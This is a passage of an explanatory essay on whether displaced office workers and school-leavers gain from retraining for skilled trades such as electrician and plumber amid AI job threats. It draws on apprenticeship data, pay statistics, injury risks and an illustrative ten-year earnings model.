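Young people without degrees may also look successful partly because graduates are doing worse. Lowrey notes that high-school graduates now have shorter spells without work than college graduates. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a think tank, showing that the unemployment gap between people with and without a college education has shrunk. That gap can shrink without any increase in work for plumbers.

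The trades pay well, though less than enthusiasts suggest. According to BLS, median annual pay in May 2024 was about $62,000 for electricians and $63,000 for plumbers, compared with $49,500 for all workers. The Detroit rate of just over $50 an hour comes to about $100,000 for a full year, so a qualified union electrician in a strong market can earn that much, but this is far from typical. Smith (2026), who started as an apprentice more than 30 years ago, points out in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* that college graduates still earn more and that rigorous research attributes much of the difference to the degree itself.

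Employers' reports of shortages need similar care. *US's skilled trades shortage could break our infrastructure* (Brewster, 2026) cites a survey in which 81% of contractors with openings struggled to hire electricians. This figure excludes contractors who had no openings, perhaps because they had no work.

Fore reports that American employers will have about 1.7 million skilled-trade openings a year until 2034, in a workforce of 18 million. If these were all new jobs, the workforce would grow by more than 9% a year. BLS expected employment to grow by 9% for electricians and 4% for plumbers over the whole decade from 2024 to 2034, so most openings must come from people leaving. About a quarter of the 18 million are over 55, but even if all of them retired by 2034, they would create only around 560,000 openings a year, a third of the total. Many of the rest probably come from people changing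 occupation. Rogelberg (2026), in *'A very leaky pipeline'*, reports that the trades have trouble keeping young workers, which creates vacancies but should also concern people considering a trade.

The 1.7 million openings also cover well over a hundred occupations. Alter cites a BLS figure of 155,000 new workers a year for electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling technicians combined. About 0.6% of the country's 26.4 million office, business and financial workers would be enough to fill those jobs for a year. BLS projections assume an economy near full employment, so they can't show what would happen if many office workers lost their jobs.

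More people are trying to enter the trades. *Gen Z Is Choosing Trade School as AI Threatens White-Collar Jobs* (Prada, 2026) reports rising enrolment at trade schools, and *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) found that apprenticeships were attracting college graduates. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) reports that some young workers are leaving office jobs for the trades because they fear AI, though others choose teaching or health care.

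But this interest probably did not cause the fall in hiring. Crowding would increase the number of people working in the trades while holding down their pay. Manual employment has been shrinking, which fits weak demand better. Entrepreneur lists high interest rates, which have frozen the housing market, and tariffs, which have raised costs for manufacturers and repair businesses. Both reduce demand for workers whether or not AI displaces anyone. It also lists tighter immigration policy, which reduces the supply of entry-level workers. That tends to raise pay, so it could hide the effect of early crowding on wages.

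If displaced office workers crowd into the trades, the first signs should be more applicants for each apprenticeship place and lower pay for first-year apprentices. Average pay for electricians could keep rising for years afterward, because most electricians qualified long ago.

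## Who gains from retraining, and how does the timeline change the answer?

A school-leaver and a 40-year-old accountant can start the same apprenticeship for the same pay, but the accountant gives up a much larger income to do it. Whether retraining is worthwhile for the accountant depends on how long the office job would have lasted and whether the trade will still take beginners when that job ends.

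### Getting in and getting qualified

Most American electricians train for four or five years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, apprentices typically do 2,000 hours of paid work a year and take classes in subjects such as electrical theory, mathematics and safety. Most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence. Plumbers follow a similar route. Some beginners start as helpers or attend a technical school, whose courses usually count towards the apprenticeship. People with construction or military experience may qualify sooner.

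According to the careers publisher Vault, apprentice plumbers usually start at 30% to 50% of an experienced worker's rate and gain 5 percentage points every six months. Over four years, that averages roughly 48% to 68% of the full rate. If experienced workers earn $65,000 a year, an apprentice would average about $31,000 to $44,000.

Union programmes can be very hard to enter. LaborPress' *IBEW Local 25’s apprenticeship drives interest in electrical trades on Long Island* reports 884 applications for one class. Nearly 500 applicants passed the aptitude test, but the union will admit only 45 to 50, or 5% to 6% of all applicants. The City of San Francisco (2026) announced that the local electrical apprenticeship would take applications on ten days in May and stop after the first 1,000.

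Many more applicants do not necessarily lead to more apprenticeship places. The Seattle radio station KUOW reports that most apprenticeship programmes accept people only when they can guarantee them a job. If a recession caused office layoffs and stopped building work, places could shrink while applications rose. When demand for workers is strong, though, programmes can grow quickly. WTAQ's *UA Local 400 has record number of first-year apprentices for fourth year* (2026) describes a pipe-trades union in Wisconsin whose first-year class grew by about 40%, to 139.

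In England, apprenticeships for electricians and plumbers usually take three and a half to four years and end with a practical assessment. Electricians don't need a personal state licence, but anyone who works on gas boilers must register with Gas Safe. Low pay is a greater obstacle for adults. Since April 2026, the legal minimum for first-year apprentices of any age has been £8 an hour, or about £15,600 for a year of 37.5-hour weeks. From the second year, apprentices aged 21 or over must get at least the ordinary adult minimum of £12.71 an hour. Many employers pay more.

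### A ten-year example

Suppose an American office worker earns $80,000 a year and could start an apprenticeship in January 2027. She would earn $45,000 a year during the four-year apprenticeship and $65,000 a year once qualified. If she stays in her office job, she loses it to AI after three years. She can then start the apprenticeship, unless crowding has closed the trade to newcomers. If it has, she takes fallback work at $35,000 a year.

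These figures are illustrative. They leave out tax, inflation and pay rises. They are also undiscounted, so a dollar in year ten counts as much as a dollar today. The table shows her total earnings over ten years, in thousands of dollars.

| Choice | Robots come after year ten | Robots cut trade pay to 35 after year six |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 570 | 450 |
| Stay, then train after the layoff | 615 | 515 |
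| Stay, then find the trade closed | 485 | 485 |

If she switches now, she earns 4 × 45 + 6 × 65 = 570. If she stays and trains later, she earns 3 × 80 + 4 × 45 + 3 × 65 = 615. That is 45 more, because she serves the same apprenticeship either way but works three years at 80 instead of three at 65. If the trade closes, she earns 3 × 80 + 7 × 35 = 485. In the right-hand column, apprentice pay also falls to 35, so the late starter earns 10 less in her final year of training.

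On these numbers, switching early leaves her better off only if the trade will close to newcomers and robots come late. If robots come after year six, switching now gives her just two years of full trade pay, and she does better by staying in the office, even if that means she can never enter the trade.

She can't know whether the trade will close. If robots come late, switching now is the better bet when she thinks the chance of closure is above about 35%. That threshold depends heavily on when AI takes over her office job.

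| Years until the layoff | Stay, then train | Stay, trade closed | Switching now is better if the chance of closure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 | 395 | 8% |
| 2 | 600 | 440 | 19% |
| 3 | 615 | 485 | 35% |
| 4 | 630 | 530 | 60% |
| 5 | 645 | 575 | Never better |

Short timelines for office work therefore strengthen the case for switching only if robots don't arrive sooner too. With a layoff after three years and a 50% chance that robots cut trade pay after year six, the threshold rises from 35% to 69%. Even if the trade is certain to close, switching now beats staying only if robots don't arrive for just over seven years.

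Other changes to the inputs can reverse the result:

- **Office pay.** If the office job pays 55, staying and training later yields only 540, so switching now is better even if the trade stays open. The tipping point is 65, the pay of a qualified tradesperson.
- **A queue for places.** If she spends two years in fallback work before an apprenticeship accepts her, waiting yields 555, less than switching now.
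- **Fallback pay.** If she can find other work at 50, staying yields 590 even if the trade closes.
- **Years left to work.** Over 20 years without capable robots, the threshold for closure falls from 35% to about 10%, because a closed trade costs her 30 in every extra year. A 30-year-old therefore has more reason to switch early than a 55-year-old.

The wait for an apprenticeship and current office pay matter most in practice. Queues already exist, and the Ohio apprentice waited two years for a place. Many office workers, such as receptionists and clerks, earn less than a qualified electrician, so they have a much better case for switching early than the consultants Todd had in mind.

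### School-leavers and the value of a degree

An 18-year-old has no office salary to give up. On the same figures, an apprenticeship yields 570 in the ten years after school. Four years of college without pay, then six years at 80, yield 480 before tuition, and 80 is generous for a first job. The graduate then earns 15 more each year than the tradesperson, so someone who leaves school in 2027 and goes to college would catch up after 16 years, in 2043, if AI had not lowered graduate pay by then.

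Over a whole career, though, the earnings advantage Smith attributes to the degree itself has often come to hundreds of thousands of dollars. It varies by subject and depends on graduating. He also notes that American students paid an average of less than $2,500 a year in tuition and fees at in-state public colleges in 2024, after grants and discounts. That removes one common argument for the trades, that a degree costs $200,000. But for a student who could be an apprentice, four years of lost pay cost much more than the tuition.

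The research on degrees covers people who graduated before AI could do much of their work. A school-leaver who accepts short timelines has reason to discount the returns it found, especially those that come late in a career. In 2025, Todd still advised most students to finish college, because a degree makes them much more employable, and usually to drop out only if they had an offer of paid work.

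### Can professionals in mid-career really switch?

Jennifer Schwab Wangers, who heads a workforce-training business, argues in Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* that displaced professionals can't simply switch to the trades. A beginner in heating and air conditioning earns $20 to $25 an hour in many areas, or about $42,000 to $52,000 for a full year. Someone who has spent 15 years building a six-figure career may have taken on a mortgage and other debts based on that salary. Schwab Wangers adds that large retraining programmes have struggled for decades to restore displaced workers' earnings, and that losing a profession can bring shame and strain marriages. She wants income support and counselling alongside training, and her own company might gain business from this.

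People who have switched happily tend to be younger. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* quotes Octavius Jackson, 25, who left university after two years to train in aircraft maintenance, partly because he thought AI was less likely to take the job. Axios also reports that all 24 students who graduated from a Philadelphia high school's welding course last year found jobs paying at least $50,000. Neither example answers Schwab Wangers' point, because a $50,000 job that is a good start for an 18-year-old would be a severe pay cut for a 45-year-old manager.

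Employers put more weight on attitudes. In *The status problem behind the skilled-trades gap*, Stoller (2026) reports that the chief executive of the job site Indeed blames a lack of respect for the trades in the United States. Indeed's chief revenue officer, Maggie Hulce, thinks people make rational choices once they can see where the demand and the salaries are. Better information would probably help school-leavers who have never considered a trade, but it would do less for professionals, who may rationally decline when they see apprentice pay.

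### What pay figures leave out

An injury can end a plumber's career long before automation does. When Smith was 20, he broke both heels in a construction accident, and surgeons rebuilt one with bone from his hip. Doctors were unsure at first whether he would be permanently disabled. Other harm, such as hearing loss from noise, builds up slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists shocks, falls and burns among electricians' common injuries, and also mentions long periods of kneeling and components that weigh up to 50 pounds. An office worker who starts at 45 would finish training at about 50, with less time to earn the money back before bad knees or shoulders force them to stop.

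The danger varies widely between trades. Smith notes that falls cause most on-the-job deaths among roofers and ironworkers, while electrocution is the main cause among power-line workers. BLS recorded about 52 deaths per 100,000 full-time roofers in 2023, roughly 15 times the rate of 3.5 for all workers.

Occupations that are safer from AI tend to have worse working conditions. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared 754 American occupations and found that those with lower AI exposure had more hazards, harsher surroundings, and more repetitive or tightly controlled work. The link weakened after Yu adjusted for physical demands, training and wages, and it was no longer statistically clear on one of the two exposure measures. The adjustment helps explain the pattern, but an office worker who switched to one of these jobs would still take on its physical demands.

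Pay also varies widely between and within trades. Median pay in May 2024 was $51,860 for solar installers, $59,810 for heating and cooling mechanics, $92,560 for power-line workers and $106,580 for lift mechanics. The lowest-paid tenth of electricians earned less than $39,430, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $106,030. A lift mechanic on median pay would earn more than the office worker in the example, so she would gain financially from switching early even if the trade stayed open to new entrants. But places in the best-paid trades are probably among the hardest to get.

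Smith thinks professionals overlook these differences. They know that few graduates become partners at a consulting firm, but they talk as if every manual worker were a well-paid union electrician. He guesses that the median blue-collar worker is a delivery driver who earns about $40,000.

### Alternatives to starting again

In a 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd advises caution about long training because the job market may change before it ends. He had doctorates and medical degrees in mind, and didn't object to a year or two of training. An apprenticeship is as long as many doctorates, but it fits one of his exceptions because apprentices do useful work while they learn. They also earn a wage throughout. An apprentice who has to leave after two years has lost less than a medical student who does the same, though neither has a qualification.

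An office worker who learns to use AI in her present job gives up no salary. If this kept the worker in the example employed for five years instead of three, she would earn 575, slightly more than if she switched now, even if the trade then closed. But the two extra years aren't guaranteed. If one person with an AI assistant can do the work of ten, as Hinton expects, being good with AI improves her chance of being the one who stays, but the other nine may have the same skill.

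Todd also recommends saving more, partly to depend less on government support if wages fall. Savings would also make it easier to retrain later. The worker in the example would lose 35 a year in pay when she became an apprentice. Having even one year of that difference saved would give her more time to apply for a good apprenticeship before she had to accept the first job offered.

Specialising within a growing trade is a better fit for people who already do manual work. Todd suggests that a construction worker could become an electrician and aim for data centres. They give up less pay than an accountant and may qualify sooner because of their experience. The electrical workers' union estimates that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre, according to Fortune (2026). Indeed found that blue-collar data-centre jobs pay 42% more per hour than all its other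 postings. Other differences between the jobs may explain part of this gap, as with the higher pay of electricians in Virginia.

Beginners may also qualify after data-centre growth has slowed. Someone who began a five-year apprenticeship in early 2025 will qualify around 2030, while Goldman Sachs expected data-centre occupancy to level off from 2027 as new space opened and demand slowed (Quartz, 2026). A qualified electrician can take data-centre work now and return to houses or factories later, but a beginner would do better to choose training that is useful in all three settings.

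Todd argued in 2026 that people who also want to influence how AI turns out should weigh that aim alongside their own job security. In his interview with Qureshi, he said that organisations working on AI risks need managers, accountants, communicators and policy staff as well as researchers, and that people without an AI background can move into such roles in a couple of months. 80,000 Hours exists to promote careers of this kind, so its optimism about how easy they are to enter deserves some caution.

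Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. An apprentice who starts in 2027 would not qualify until about 2031, and would be in training during the years when Todd thinks people may have the most influence. Tradespeople can still donate or campaign, which Todd also recommends, without changing careers.
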